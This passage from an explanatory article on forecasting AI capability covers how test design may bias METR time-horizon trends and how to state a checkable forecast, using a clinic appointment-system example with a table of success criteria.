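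Test designers can also affect the trend unintentionally, because they choose tasks that suit current models and those expected soon. Kwa says that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Lewis therefore suspects that the acceleration in 2024 might come from the tests. It appears in both time horizons and the Epoch index, but if both measures have this flaw, they would agree even if progress hadn't sped up.

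This is a serious problem for claims that AI capability as a whole is accelerating, and for any forecast that depends on how quickly successive doublings get easier. It affects the delay formula less, because everything in the formula is in hours. Even if hours are a poor scale of intelligence, there is still an answer to when the horizon on these tasks will pass 167 hours, and to whether horizons on two fixed sets of tasks are doubling at different rates.

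But the answers apply only to those tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, didn't predict whether a model would succeed, although price should roughly reflect how long a job takes. A forecaster can avoid much of the difficulty by predicting that agents will complete a particular kind of job by a particular date, because that prediction can be checked without a scale of capability.

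### Writing a forecast that someone can check

"AI will handle month-long projects by 2029" could be true of copied programs and false of the clinic. A useful forecast names the class of task, the success rate and the human help allowed. It should also say who judges success and what the agent may cost. For the clinic, those choices might look like this:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Class of task | Replacing a small clinic's appointment system, starting from the manager's email |
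| Success rate | At least 10 of 20 clinics |
| Human help | Staff answer questions, and the manager settles disputes and approves irreversible steps |
| Judge | The manager and the three offices, three months after launch |
| Cost | No more than a human developer |
| Condition | No deliberate slowdown of AI development |

The last row matters because forecasters often leave it unstated. The AI Futures Project realized in August that it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention. It now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, so its dates are earlier than those of someone who expects regulation but otherwise agrees.

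A forecast should assign a probability to each explanation instead of averaging the dates they imply. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the first row of the 167-hour example, 50% to the second and 30% to the third. The average wait is 29 months, which gives a date of spring 2029 that matches none of the three rows. Stating a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2029 is more informative. An actual forecast would also need some probability for larger gaps and for a trend that speeds up or stops.

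Finally, a forecaster should say in advance which results would change the forecast. Tadepalli complains that people's updates after METR's assessment were "suspiciously asymmetric", and a written commitment makes such asymmetry easier to detect. In the illustrative example, the project horizon starts at 1.25 hours (40 divided by 32). A year later it should be about 13 hours if there is only a level gap, but about 4 hours if the project horizon also grows more slowly, doubling every seven months.

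The forecaster could therefore promise to move towards the earlier date if repeating the test in November 2027 gives 10 hours or more, and towards the later one if it gives 5 or less. Measurements of the best models are often uncertain by a factor of two or more in either direction, so a single result might not show which case is right. By November 2028, the predictions would be about 127 hours and 13 hours, so even a rough measurement could distinguish them.
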